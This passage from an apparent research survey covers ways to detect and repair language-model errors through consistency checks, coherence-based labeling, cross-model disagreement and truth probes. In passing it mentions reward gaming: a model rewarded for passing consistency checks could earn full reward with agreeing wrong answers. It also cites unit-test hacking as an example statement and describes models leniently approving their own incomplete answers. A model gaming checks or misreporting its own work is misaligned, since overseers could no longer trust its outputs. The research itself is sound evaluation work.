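MaxSAT labels each statement true or false without giving a probability, and a raw confidence of 0.95 counts as strong support even if the model is often wrong when it reports 0.95. Hou and colleagues designed BTProp to avoid both problems. It measures how reliable a given confidence score is and returns a probability that the original claim is true.

BTProp starts with one claim and builds a tree of related claims. If the claim contains several facts, the model splits it into parts. Otherwise, the model either writes premises that support or contradict the claim or samples possible corrections to it. It then repeats the process for each new claim, up to two levels deep. A natural language inference model labels the relations between claims. The main model scores most claims by judging whether they are true or false, but corrections automatically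 get a score of 1.

Hou and colleagues used 120 labeled examples to find out how often true and false statements receive each score:

| Score from the model | Below 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True statements | 12% | 5% | 10% | 8% | 65% |
| False statements | 30% | 10% | 15% | 13% | 32% |

Almost a third of false statements got a score of at least 0.9. If true and false statements are equally common, a statement with a score that high is true only 67% of the time.

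Suppose the model gives a claim a score of 0.1, and the tree contains two equivalent claims with scores of 0.95. BTProp assumes even odds at the start. The score of 0.1 is more common among false statements, so it changes the odds to 0.12/0.30, or 0.4, which is a probability of 0.29. Each equivalent claim multiplies the odds by 0.65/0.32, or 2.03. The final odds are

0.4 × 2.03 × 2.03 = 1.65,

which is a probability of 0.62. The related claims have turned a probable falsehood into a probable truth, but not a certain one. Treating the three scores as real probabilities would have given 0.98.

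Looser relations between claims provide weaker evidence. In another example from Hou and colleagues, the model gives a score of 0.1 to the true claim that a star's temperature depends on its mass and energy. The tree contains one claim that follows from it and another that contradicts it. Suppose these score 0.95 and 0.1, which both support the original claim. A false claim can still have true consequences, and two contradictory claims can both be false. BTProp assumes that each of these happens half the time, so the first score multiplies the odds that the original claim is true by only 1.34 and the second by 1.43. The final odds are 0.77, a probability of 0.43, so correcting the mistake would take more related claims.

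The table compares the AUROC of BTProp with that of GPT-3.5's own scores and SelfCheckGPT, the method based on repeated sampling.

| Text to check | Own score | SelfCheckGPT | BTProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.731 | 0.826 | 0.807 |
| Science | 0.755 | 0.774 | 0.791 |
| Single facts on various topics | 0.760 | 0.749 | 0.794 |

BTProp improved on the model's own score by 0.034 to 0.076, but SelfCheckGPT did better on biographies. With the smaller model Llama 3 8B, SelfCheckGPT again did better on biographies, while BTProp was level or slightly ahead on the other two datasets.

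Using poorly chosen related claims can be worse than using none. On the science texts, BTProp had an AUROC of 0.679 when it could only split claims and 0.702 when it could only write premises, both below the model's own score. Of the strategies tested alone, sampling corrected versions did best, at 0.774. This is close to repeated sampling, because the model turns the claim into a question and answers it five times.

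### Repairing newer models

Newer models still contradict themselves often enough that their answers need correcting. *Logical Consistency Under Pressure* tested eighteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on its benchmark, ConsistencyBench, which has 493 sets of logically linked questions. GPT-4.1 did best, answering 83.0% of the questions correctly, but its answers were fully consistent in only 46.7% of the sets.

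Scattered mistakes would produce roughly that gap. The sets average about four questions, so if each answer independently had an 83% chance of being right, all the answers would be right in about 49% of sets. Scattered mistakes are also the easiest to repair. The researchers used natural language inference to detect contradictions and revise answers as the models worked. Across 17 models, this raised the share of consistent sets by an average of 6.6 points and accuracy by 2.8 points.

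Other methods translate the answers into formal logic and use a solver to find the contradictions. Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, wrote 390 cases about subjects such as scheduling and access rights, each with several linked questions. For each question, the model had to decide whether a statement followed from the facts of the case, contradicted them or did neither.

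After each answer, the solver checks whether all the model's answers so far are consistent with each other and with the facts. If not, it finds an *unsatisfiable core*, a group of answers that cannot all be true. The model receives this group and revises its answers. The method chooses the repair that withdraws the fewest earlier answers. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-R1.

| Method | Accuracy | Sets without contradictions | Time, relative to a direct answer |
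|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 80% | 56% | 1.00 |
| Written reasoning first | 84% | 60% | 1.16 |
| Majority of 20 samples | 86% | 63% | 2.75 |
| Solver detects contradictions | 82% | 88% | 1.30 |
| Solver and repair | 85% | 94% | 1.55 |

Repair removed most of the contradictions, but accuracy improved much less. For all five models in this comparison, repair was one point more accurate than written reasoning and one point less accurate than the majority answer from 20 samples. It took much less time than sampling.

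Part of the reason is that a model can remove a contradiction without finding the right answer. If it changes an answer to "unknown", that answer can no longer conflict with the others. But Salla and colleagues found that the total share of "unknown" answers hardly changed, so this wasn't the main source of the gain in consistency.

The preference for keeping earlier answers could also preserve mistakes. If the model's first answer is wrong and a later, correct answer contradicts it, the solver may withdraw the correct one. The solver is more reliable when a single answer conflicts with the given facts of the case, because that answer must be wrong if the translation into logic is accurate.

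*LogicVault* similarly stores the model's earlier answers in formal logic and, when answers conflict, sends the smallest conflicting group back to the model. It reduced contradictions by 78% across six models and improved accuracy on three tests of logical reasoning.

### Labeling a whole dataset at once

The same principle can label thousands of examples without an answer key. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) presents *internal coherence maximization* (ICM), which searches for the set of labels that fit together best according to the model, and then trains the model on them.

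The score of a set of labels has two parts:

score = α × mutual predictability − number of inconsistencies.

*Mutual predictability* measures how well the model can guess each label from all the others. It is the sum of the log probabilities that the model gives to the labels. Inconsistencies are violations of simple rules, such as that two different answers to a mathematics problem cannot both be right. The number α sets the balance between mutual predictability and inconsistencies.

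Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements:

- Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- Honesty is more harmless than lying.
- Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
- Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

The rules require that exactly one statement in each opposite pair is true, which leaves 4 of the 16 possible sets of labels. One of the four marks both honesty and correct code as more harmless, and another does the same for lying and hacking. Both sets follow the rules, but the one that favors honesty and correct code scores highest because the model's existing idea of harmlessness makes its labels easier to predict from each other.

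A real dataset has far too many combinations to try, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. Pick another example and let the model label it after seeing the current labels.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, consider every consistent pair of labels for the two examples and choose the pair with the best score.
4. Keep the change if the total score rises. If it falls, keep the change only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.

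Because of step 3, a correct new label can replace an old wrong one. ICM can also return to examples it has already labeled.

Wen and colleagues trained Llama 3 models on the resulting labels and compared them with models trained on each dataset's own labels or on labels from GPT-4o. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Task | ICM's labels | Dataset's own labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
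| Is this solution to a math problem correct? | 77.0 | 78.1 | 75.1 |
| Is this answer to a TruthfulQA question true? | 90.9 | 92.0 | 81.9 |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0 | 65.5 | 65.2 |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7 | 80.5 | 77.0 |

ICM came within about a point of the correct labels on three tasks and beat human annotators' labels at judging which reply is better. People were right only 60% of the time on the blog posts.

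Logical consistency contributed less than mutual predictability. Removing the consistency rules hurt ICM only moderately on TruthfulQA, but the rules were essential for comparing replies, because without them ICM almost always gave every example the same label. Contrast-consistent search, an earlier method that uses consistency without mutual predictability, looks inside the network for a pattern that gives opposite values to a statement and its negation. It reached only 67% on the math solutions, 63% on TruthfulQA and 53% on the replies.

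### Coherent labels for the wrong concept

ICM finds whichever concept makes the labels easiest for the model to predict, and that may not be the concept the user wants. To show this, Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers any poem that contains the word "sun". They asked the model only which of two poems was better, and ICM's labels were no more accurate than random guesses.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found similar failures on more realistic tasks. They did not test ICM, but they did test a method that needs less compute and had matched ICM's accuracy in earlier work. It repeatedly relabels examples using the model's previous labels. When they asked for labels of the factual accuracy of political statements, almost every method's labels matched the speakers' political leanings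 better than the facts. On math problems, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt included a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution.

The methods were also too confident about questions without a factual answer. When Canavan and colleagues mixed math solutions with statements of political values, the methods gave the political statements scores about as extreme as those for the math. A user can't tell from the coherence of a set of labels that some of them are meaningless.

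In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that the model would give all of them together, with each answer conditional on the previous ones. ICM optimizes a close variant in which each label depends on all the others. The information that improves accuracy comes from the model's original training text. They prove that, when some correct labels are available, favoring coherent answers gives the best worst-case guarantee of its type if the model's initial probabilities are as close as possible to those of the process that generates the correct answers. Their account of when the method works without labels is still a conjecture.

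### When repair improves accuracy

Repair needs a confidence signal that can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. When a model contradicts itself on a yes/no question and its negation, exactly one of the two answers is right. If the right and wrong answers in such pairs are typical of right and wrong answers overall, the right one has the higher confidence with a probability equal to the signal's AUROC. In the earlier example with 80% accuracy and independent errors, both answers were right in 64% of pairs and they contradicted each other in 32%. With an AUROC of 0.75, about what Hou and colleagues found for GPT-3.5's own scores, keeping the more confident answer raises accuracy from 80% to 88%. With an AUROC of 0.6, accuracy rises only to 83%.

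Changing answers to remove contradictions can lower accuracy if the related questions are much harder than the original. With Llama-3.1's accuracies on plain and negated sentences, the original answer was right in about 95% of contradictions. Keeping the more confident answer would be right in only 75% of them, and would lower accuracy from 95.5% to 86%. A weight that accounts for question type avoids this, but setting it requires some graded answers.

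Errors in the relations between answers do as much harm as errors in the confidences. Suppose the first example were about a Manx, a breed of cat known for having no tail, instead of a poodle. If the weights are 0.9 for "a Manx is a cat", 0.8 for "cats have tails" and 0.6 for "a Manx has no tail", the solver does the same calculation as before and rejects the last answer, even though it is correct. Translating answers into formal logic adds more errors. When Salla and colleagues checked 100 cases by hand, the model had translated about 93% of its answers correctly. If such errors are independent, about 30% of sets with five answers contain at least one bad translation, although in the cases they examined, these errors produced "unknown" instead of a false verdict.

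Finally, the wrong answers have to be scattered among right ones. Suppose a model that is right 80% of the time answers five equivalent questions and keeps the majority answer. If its errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. If, as in the earlier example, fixed misconceptions affect 15% of questions and cause most of its errors, the majority is right only 85% of the time. When most of the answers share the same mistake, the vote keeps it, and rejecting the minority may remove the only correct answer.

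Information from outside the model can help when the model's own answers don't settle which one is wrong. After the first tenth of the questions, Kassner and colleagues had a person correct the wrong answers, about six on average, and then let the solver continue. Beyond the direct effect of those corrections, the final F1 score and consistency each rose by two points.

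## Errors that stay consistent under every check

When every related answer contains the same mistake, no two answers conflict and there is nothing to repair. Suppose a model has picked up the common mistake that Sydney is the capital of Australia. It might pass a whole series of checks like this:

| Question | Kind of check | Model's reply | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | Original question | Sydney | Canberra |
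| Is it true that Sydney is not Australia's capital? | Negation | No | Yes |
| Which city is Australia's seat of government? | Rewording | Sydney | Canberra |
| Sydney is the capital of which country? | Reverse task | Australia | None |
| Is Australia's capital on the coast? | Consequence | Yes | No |
| Which state or territory is it in? | Consequence | New South Wales | Australian Capital Territory |

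All six replies are wrong but consistent with one another. Sydney really is on the coast and in New South Wales, so the model's correct knowledge of the city combines with the false premise to produce more false answers that agree with that premise. Asking more questions about Sydney therefore adds little. "Which country has Canberra as its capital?" is more likely to produce a contradiction, because it tests the same fact starting from Canberra. But if the model has never learned what Canberra is, that question may not help either.

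### Where consistent errors come from

One likely source of these errors is false claims that appear often in the training text. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) gave 16 models multiple-choice questions under several versions of the prompt, for example with the sample questions at the start in a different order. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, GPT-NeoX-20B was right 20% of the time on average and gave the same answer under every version of the prompt on 77% of the questions. Because its average accuracy was 20%, it can have been right every time on at most 20% of the questions, so it repeated the same wrong answer on at least 57%. Its unchanging answers were therefore right at most 26% of the time. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was more accurate, the maximum was 47%.

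Two models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how often they are consistently wrong. Llama-2-13B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct both answered about 35% of the Med-HALT medical questions correctly. Shuffling the answer options changed Llama 2's answers to 61% of the questions, but Llama 3's to only 31%. By the same arithmetic, Llama 3 was consistently wrong on at least 34% of the questions, and Llama 2 on at least 5%.

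A misreading can also survive many checks. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, recall an example from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people readily answer two, even though they know it was Noah's ark. If a model makes this mistake, a rewording that keeps the name Moses will probably get the same answer, so asking who built the ark would be a better check.

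Training can make a model more consistent without making it more accurate. In one of Ganesh and colleagues' medical cases, doctors are testing a patient who is 28 weeks pregnant for Lyme disease. Llama-3-8B changed its answer when the order of the options changed. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the version further trained to follow instructions, chose tetracycline every time, although that drug has known risks in pregnancy.

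Ding found something similar on a larger scale with GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. Graduate students ran the tests for a course, each with their own prompt. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples on 77% of the GPQA science results, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The smaller model reached that level of agreement less often, on 62% of results, but its most common answer was right slightly more often (52% against 48%). On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who tested it. Ding suggests that training on human feedback may concentrate a model's probability on one answer whether or not it is right, but did not test this.

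A developer could also reward a model directly for passing consistency checks. The model could then earn the full reward with wrong answers that agree with each other, so passing the checks would become weaker evidence of correctness even as the pass rate rose.

### Fifteen identical wrong answers

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common such errors are and how well existing methods detect them. They recorded each model's answer to a question with randomness turned off. If it was wrong, they drew 15 more answers with moderate randomness. They counted the error as consistent only if all 16 answers had the same meaning.

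They did this for nine model sizes, from Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters to Qwen2.5 with 72 billion, on science questions from the SciQ dataset and on trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many consistent errors, or slightly more. So a larger share of the larger models' errors were ones that repeated sampling cannot detect.

Tan and colleagues then tested four kinds of detector on four models. For each model they built two test sets with the same correct answers and the same number of wrong ones. The wrong answers were all inconsistent in one set and all consistent in the other. The table shows AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ. A *probe* is a small classifier that learns from graded answers to recognize errors from the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

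| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe trained on trivia | 0.91 | 0.73 |

Semantic entropy had the largest drop in every combination of model and question set, and its AUROC on consistent errors ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. A value below 0.5 means that the detector tended to rate wrong answers as more trustworthy than right ones. The test nearly guaranteed this result, because Tan and colleagues chose errors on which repeated samples agreed, leaving semantic entropy no disagreement to detect, while some of the correct answers did vary. The drops for the other detectors are more informative, because those detectors don't use repeated samples. These drops show that consistent errors also tend to resemble correct answers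 in the model's word probabilities, in its rating of its own answer and, to a lesser extent, in its activations.

### Do related questions expose them?

Tan and colleagues asked the identical question every time, so the consistent errors they found had been checked only by repeated sampling. A check with related questions can still detect such errors. For example, MetaQA detected the false claim that people use about 10% of their brains, which repeated sampling missed.

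Kim, Gal and colleagues provide the best evidence on rewording. They collected wrong answers to factual questions from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, then asked each question again in up to 30 other wordings, with several instructions and five settings for randomness. With ten wordings per question, the errors divided as follows:

| What happened when they asked again | Models told only to answer | Models also invited to say "I don't know" |
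|---|---|---|
| At least one version got the right answer | 62% | 64% |
| Never right, but unsure at least once | 2% | 32% |
| Never right and never unsure | 36% | 4% |

For at least 62% of the errors, the model gave the right answer to some other version of the question, so a consistency check could have exposed them. But the right answer was often rare, appearing in a median of 17% of wordings for Gemma and 13% for Llama. If each rewording has a 13% chance of getting the right answer, five rewordings will produce it at least once only about half the time, and a majority vote among them will nearly always keep the error.

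The 36% in the bottom row covers questions answered wrongly in every version, but the wrong answers did not have to match. Different wrong answers fail the check, so 36% is not the share of errors that would pass every rewording check. Adding wordings can lower the figure but not raise it, because one right answer is enough to move a question to the top row.

Inviting the model to admit uncertainty cut the figure in the bottom row from 36% to 4%, which means the model stayed confident in many of these errors only because the prompt gave it no way to express doubt. Seven detectors based on uncertainty missed 50% of the remaining errors on average, compared with 36% of the errors that the model corrected in at least one version of the question.

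A model may also know a fact and still be confidently wrong about it. *HACK* (2025) found that when models gave wrong answers despite knowing the fact, 9% to 43% of those answers came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) also found confident errors of this kind in Llama and Gemma models. A related question has a real chance of drawing out the correct fact in these cases, but if the model never learned the fact, it can at most show that the answer was a guess.

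Many errors pass the other checks, but tests of those checks don't explain why. MetaQA missed about half of GPT-4o's wrong answers, and checking the steps missed between 30% and 61% of GPT-5.1's. Neither study separated the errors that pass repeated sampling from the rest, so it is unclear how many errors would pass both repeated sampling and a check with related questions.

### When a model reviews its own work

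Mancoridis and Hitzig studied models reviewing their own output, as many automated systems have them do, on 12 kinds of task. In one, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, and then had to solve the rewritten question. In another, Gemini 2.5 Pro described the six-yard line on a soccer field, listed its attributes, and then rejected its own list.

Self-agreement was linked to confirmed medical mistakes in comparisons between models, but not within a single model. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, a model whose agreement was 0.1 higher had about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake, after adjusting for the models' scores on ordinary medical exam questions. This estimate is imprecise because it depends on differences among only ten models. Within a single model, the same difference in agreement went with only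 1.5% higher odds, so a doctor using one of these models could not tell from its agreement on a medical concept whether it was likely to make a mistake there.

Much of the link across models came from one task, in which a model writes an answer with an incomplete explanation and then judges it. Models that approved such answers tended to make more of the confirmed mistakes. The incomplete answers resemble a common failure in triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, where a model gives roughly the right advice but leaves out a safety warning. A model that reviews leniently approves its own omissions, and the test counts this as consistency. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they could not fully separate consistency from a general tendency to say yes.

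### Asking a second model

A different model may not make the same mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made consistent errors.

They used this to improve their probes. The second model reads the question together with the first model's answer, and a new probe learns to recognize errors from the second model's activations. The final score is a weighted average of the two probes' scores. On consistent errors, adding the second model raised AUROC in all eight combinations of model and question set, by 0.015 to 0.082 when the probes had trained on the same kind of question and by 0.050 to 0.100 when they had not. For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.87 in the first case and from 0.73 to 0.83 in the second.

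A second model with only 3 billion parameters improved the detection of Qwen2.5-7B's errors from 0.825 to as much as 0.845, and Llama-3.1-70B raised it to 0.879. But training a probe requires graded answers, so someone without an answer key can't build one from scratch.

Two methods from 2026 need no graded answers. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compare a model's answers with those of other models of similar size. If s is the average similarity among the model's own samples and c is their average similarity to the other models' answers, then

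total uncertainty = (1 − s) + (s − c) = 1 − c.

The term 1 − s is the usual repeated-sampling score, and s − c measures how much more the model's answers agree with each other than with other models' answers. Suppose a model repeats an answer almost word for word, so that s is 0.95, but other models answer quite differently, so that c is 0.40. Repeated sampling alone gives an uncertainty of 0.05, but the total is 0.60, because s cancels out of the sum and leaves 1 − c.

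Hamidieh and colleagues tested this on ten tasks and five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their total score separated right from wrong answers better than repeated sampling did, with both methods using ten samples per question. The gap s − c was most useful where the model agreed with itself most. Among the 5% of answers with the highest self-agreement, the gap was significantly larger for wrong answers than for right ones. The gap worked best on tasks with one correct answer, such as factual questions and translation.

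Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have the second model read the answer without writing anything. They measure how improbable the answer is under that model by its *perplexity*, which is 2 if the model gave each word a probability of 0.5 and 100 if it gave each one 0.01. In their example, Llama-3-8B says the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, when the correct year is 1941. Qwen2.5-7B, the second model, gives "1942" a low probability.

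On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, the second model's surprise averaged an AUROC of 0.73 across 15 model pairs, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. Some of the best results came from pairing models of similar size from different developers. The method failed when the two models had the same gaps in their knowledge. When Qwen2.5-7B read Mistral-7B's answers to trivia questions, its surprise had an AUROC of 0.42, while Mistral's own uncertainty reached 0.85.

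A simpler option is to have the second model answer the question and see whether the two answers match. In the pairs whose accuracy differed by more than 5 points, this check had an AUROC of 0.90 on school mathematics problems, against 0.62 for surprise and 0.73 for semantic entropy. But the second model was the more accurate one in those pairs, so someone who already has its answer may do better to use that answer than to treat it as a check on the first.

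### When different models make the same mistake

Other studies found that different models often make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In a second dataset, with 349 models and questions with up to ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

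Models from the same company or with the same design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors with one another, even when they came from different companies, which makes one strong model less useful for checking another.

In a smaller comparison of GPT and Claude models, Ding found that GPT and the two smaller Claude models tested, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would produce. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a higher overlap. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

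These figures don't conflict with Tan and colleagues' 9.6%, because they measure different things. Suppose one model gets 100 questions wrong, a second model also gets 40 of those wrong, and they give the same wrong answer to 24. When both are wrong, they agree 60% of the time, as in Kim, Garg and colleagues' data. But the second model repeats only 24% of the first one's errors, because it gets the other questions right or makes a different mistake. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a third measure, which divides the shared errors by the questions at least one model gets wrong. If the second model also gets 20 questions wrong that the first gets right, that measure is 24 out of 120, or 20%.

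Tan and colleagues' figure is even lower for two further reasons. Their questions had no fixed options, so there were many more ways to be wrong, and they counted an error as shared only if the second model also repeated it in every sample. Their result also comes from only one pair of models.

A second model's agreement is stronger evidence that a particular answer is correct when that model repeats a smaller share of the first model's errors. If the second model confirms 90% of the first one's right answers, its agreement multiplies the odds of being right by 9 when it repeats 10% of the wrong ones, but by only 1.8 when it repeats 50%.

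### Probes trained only on negation

Another approach is to look for a representation of truth in the model's activations and ignore what it writes. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search, one of the methods that internal coherence maximization outperformed in the previous section. It searches the activations using a consistency rule instead of an answer key. The researchers reasoned that if a statement is true, its negation is false, and that few other features in a language model would follow this rule.

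The method takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and feeds the model two texts, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No". After subtracting the average difference between the two kinds of ending, it trains a probe that turns the activations for each text into a probability, p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training makes the following loss as small as possible across many questions:

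loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second discourages the probe from always answering 0.5. The loss is 0.01 for a probe that gives 0.9 and 0.1, 0.25 for one that gives 0.5 and 0.5, and 1.45 for one that gives 0.9 to both.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can minimize this loss without tracking truth. For any feature that each question either has or lacks, such as containing the word "banana", a probe can give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 to questions that have the feature, and the reverse to the others. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is 0, the lowest possible value and the same as for a probe that tracks truth perfectly.

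The proof shows that such probes exist but not that training will find them, so Farquhar, Varma and colleagues ran experiments. They used the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla and a set of movie reviews, where the fact to discover was whether a review is positive. The probes were accurate on ordinary prompts. When the researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and many of the probes instead detected perfectly which word had been added.

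More realistic distractions also misled the probes. When the prompt stated whether a character named Alice thought the review was positive, the probes learned to predict her opinion. In another test the prompt only described her general views, and almost half of the probes still learned her opinion on the affected questions. Simple methods that look for the most prominent pattern in the activations, without the negation rule, gave similar results. This suggests Burns and colleagues' method succeeds when truth is the most prominent feature. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to fix this problem by grouping the activations and removing other prominent features before training.

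Even when a probe does track truth, negation alone can't show which end of its scale means "true". Its probabilities, like a set of yes/no answers, stay consistent if all of them are reversed. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) explains that researchers settle this by testing the probe on graded answers and reversing it if it scores worse than chance.

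## Whether the checks add anything to the model's own confidence

Language models can often provide a confidence signal for their answers. Some return word probabilities with the answer, and asking a model to rate its answer takes only one more call. A consistency check is worth its extra calls only if it catches errors that these signals miss. If it does, then among answers with the same confidence, those that pass the check should be right more often than those that fail.

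A check can have a good AUROC and still add no information beyond the model's own confidence. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers. It is 95% confident in 600 of them and 40% confident in the other 400, and its accuracy in each group matches its confidence. Check A passes 90% of the high-confidence answers and 10% of the low-confidence ones, whether or not they are right. Check B passes 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong answers in both groups.

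| Confidence | Result | Right answers, check A | Right answers, check B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Pass | 513 of 540 (95%) | 456 of 471 (97%) |
| 95% | Fail | 57 of 60 (95%) | 114 of 129 (88%) |
| 40% | Pass | 16 of 40 (40%) | 128 of 248 (52%) |
| 40% | Fail | 144 of 360 (40%) | 32 of 152 (21%) |

Only check B improves on the model's own confidence as a predictor of whether an answer is right. Confidence alone has an AUROC of 0.83. Adding check B raises this to 0.88, while adding check A leaves it at 0.83. Check A is much better on its own, with an AUROC of 0.77 compared with 0.65 for check B, and 91% of the answers that pass it are right, compared with 48% of those that fail. But passing check A indicates only that the model was probably confident.

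A real check behaves like check A if its failures come from the same hesitation that the word probabilities already show.

### Three ways to run the test

The table above uses the simplest method, which is to sort graded answers into bands of similar confidence and compare passes with failures inside each band. The bands have to be narrow. In a band from 50% to 90%, the passing answers might be right more often only because most of them are near 90%. Narrow bands require many graded answers, especially where the model is confident, because errors are rare there. Check B's result in the top band depends on 30 wrong answers out of 600.

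A regression uses all the answers at once. It fits an equation such as

ln(odds that the answer is right) = β₀ + β₁c + β₂s,

where c is the log odds of the model's stated or measured confidence and s is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If β₂ is 0, the check adds nothing. Otherwise, a passing answer has e^β₂ times the odds of a failing answer with the same confidence. For check A β₂ is 0, and for check B it is 1.39, which multiplies the odds by 4. The size of the gain is the difference in AUROC between the equation with the check and the equation without it, measured on answers that played no part in the fitting.

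Both methods can credit a check with an improvement that more samples of the same question would also give. A confidence score based on five repeated samples is noisy, since a model that gives an answer 70% of the time will still give it in all five samples about 17% of the time. Almost any further evidence will improve on such a score, including five more samples. So a third method compares signals that use an equal number of model calls. A check that uses ten calls, including those for writing and verifying the related questions, should be compared with ten samples of the original question.

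Most published comparisons evaluate each signal separately. They can show which signal is best alone, but checks A and B illustrate why that isn't enough.

### Repeated samples against word probabilities

Repeated sampling has the most evidence. Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, drew 40 answers per question from eleven models on nine sets of reasoning problems. They took the most common answer as final and used the share of samples that gave it as the confidence. For LLaMA-70B, this measure had a Brier score of 0.154, against 0.252 for word probabilities (lower is better). For GPT-4, it had a score of 0.119, against 0.154 when the model rated its answer in words such as "likely".

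Lyu and colleagues also tried two other ways of turning samples into a score. One was the gap between the shares of the top two answers. If the most common answer has 50% of the samples, the gap is 0.01 when a second answer has 49%, and 0.44 when nine other answers split the remaining half evenly. In practice the choice of score mattered little. The gap was slightly better than the simple share for GPT-4 (0.114), and the share was better for nearly all the open models.

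The word probabilities in this study were a weak baseline. For seven of the eight open models they scored 0.324 to 0.523, far worse than the 0.25 a constant 50% would get, so the raw numbers were badly overconfident or underconfident. Rescaling them on some graded answers would have removed much of that penalty without any extra calls. The probabilities were also averaged over everything the model wrote, which in four of the five prompt styles included its reasoning, so they reflected how predictable the reasoning was as well as how sure the model was of its answer.

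Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, tested the assumption behind all such methods. They separated three versions of it:

- A correct answer is more similar to the other correct answers than a wrong answer is.
- Correct answers are more similar to one another than wrong answers are to one another.
- A correct answer is more similar to all the other samples, right or wrong, than a wrong answer is.

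Only the last version is useful without an answer key. All three held on average on all eight datasets, which covered question answering, summaries and database queries, but the last had the weakest support. It also concerns similarity alone, so it does not imply that similarity still separates right answers from wrong ones when confidence is equal.

Xiao and colleagues then used each answer's average similarity to the other samples as its confidence, and this beat word probabilities on three datasets. Two other studies found much smaller differences, or found that word probabilities did better. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (Cole, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used Google's PaLM, and *The First Token Knows* (Gabriel and Wang, 2026) used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows AUROC.

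| Questions | Model | Samples | Agreement among samples | Word probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (conversations about a text) | Granite 13B | 30 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Spider (database queries) | Code Llama 34B | 30 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA | Granite 13B | 30 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| TriviaQA | PaLM | 10 | 0.844 | 0.826 |
| Natural Questions (clear ones only) | PaLM | 10 | 0.830 | 0.843 |
| TriviaQA | Three small models | 10 | 0.748 | 0.764 |
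| PopQA (facts about named subjects) | Three small models | 10 | 0.839 | 0.875 |

Part of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how the studies were set up. Xiao and colleagues drew their samples at six levels of randomness, some of them high, and graded every sample. High randomness produces stray errors that resemble no other answer, so they are easy to spot by comparing samples. Cole and colleagues and Gabriel and Wang graded the single answer a model gives with randomness off.

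Cole and colleagues found that the gains from sampling were also larger on ambiguous questions than on clear ones. They give the example "Where does the new fallout game take place?", which has a different answer for each game in the series. Here, disagreement among the samples may come more from the question's ambiguity than from gaps in the model's knowledge.

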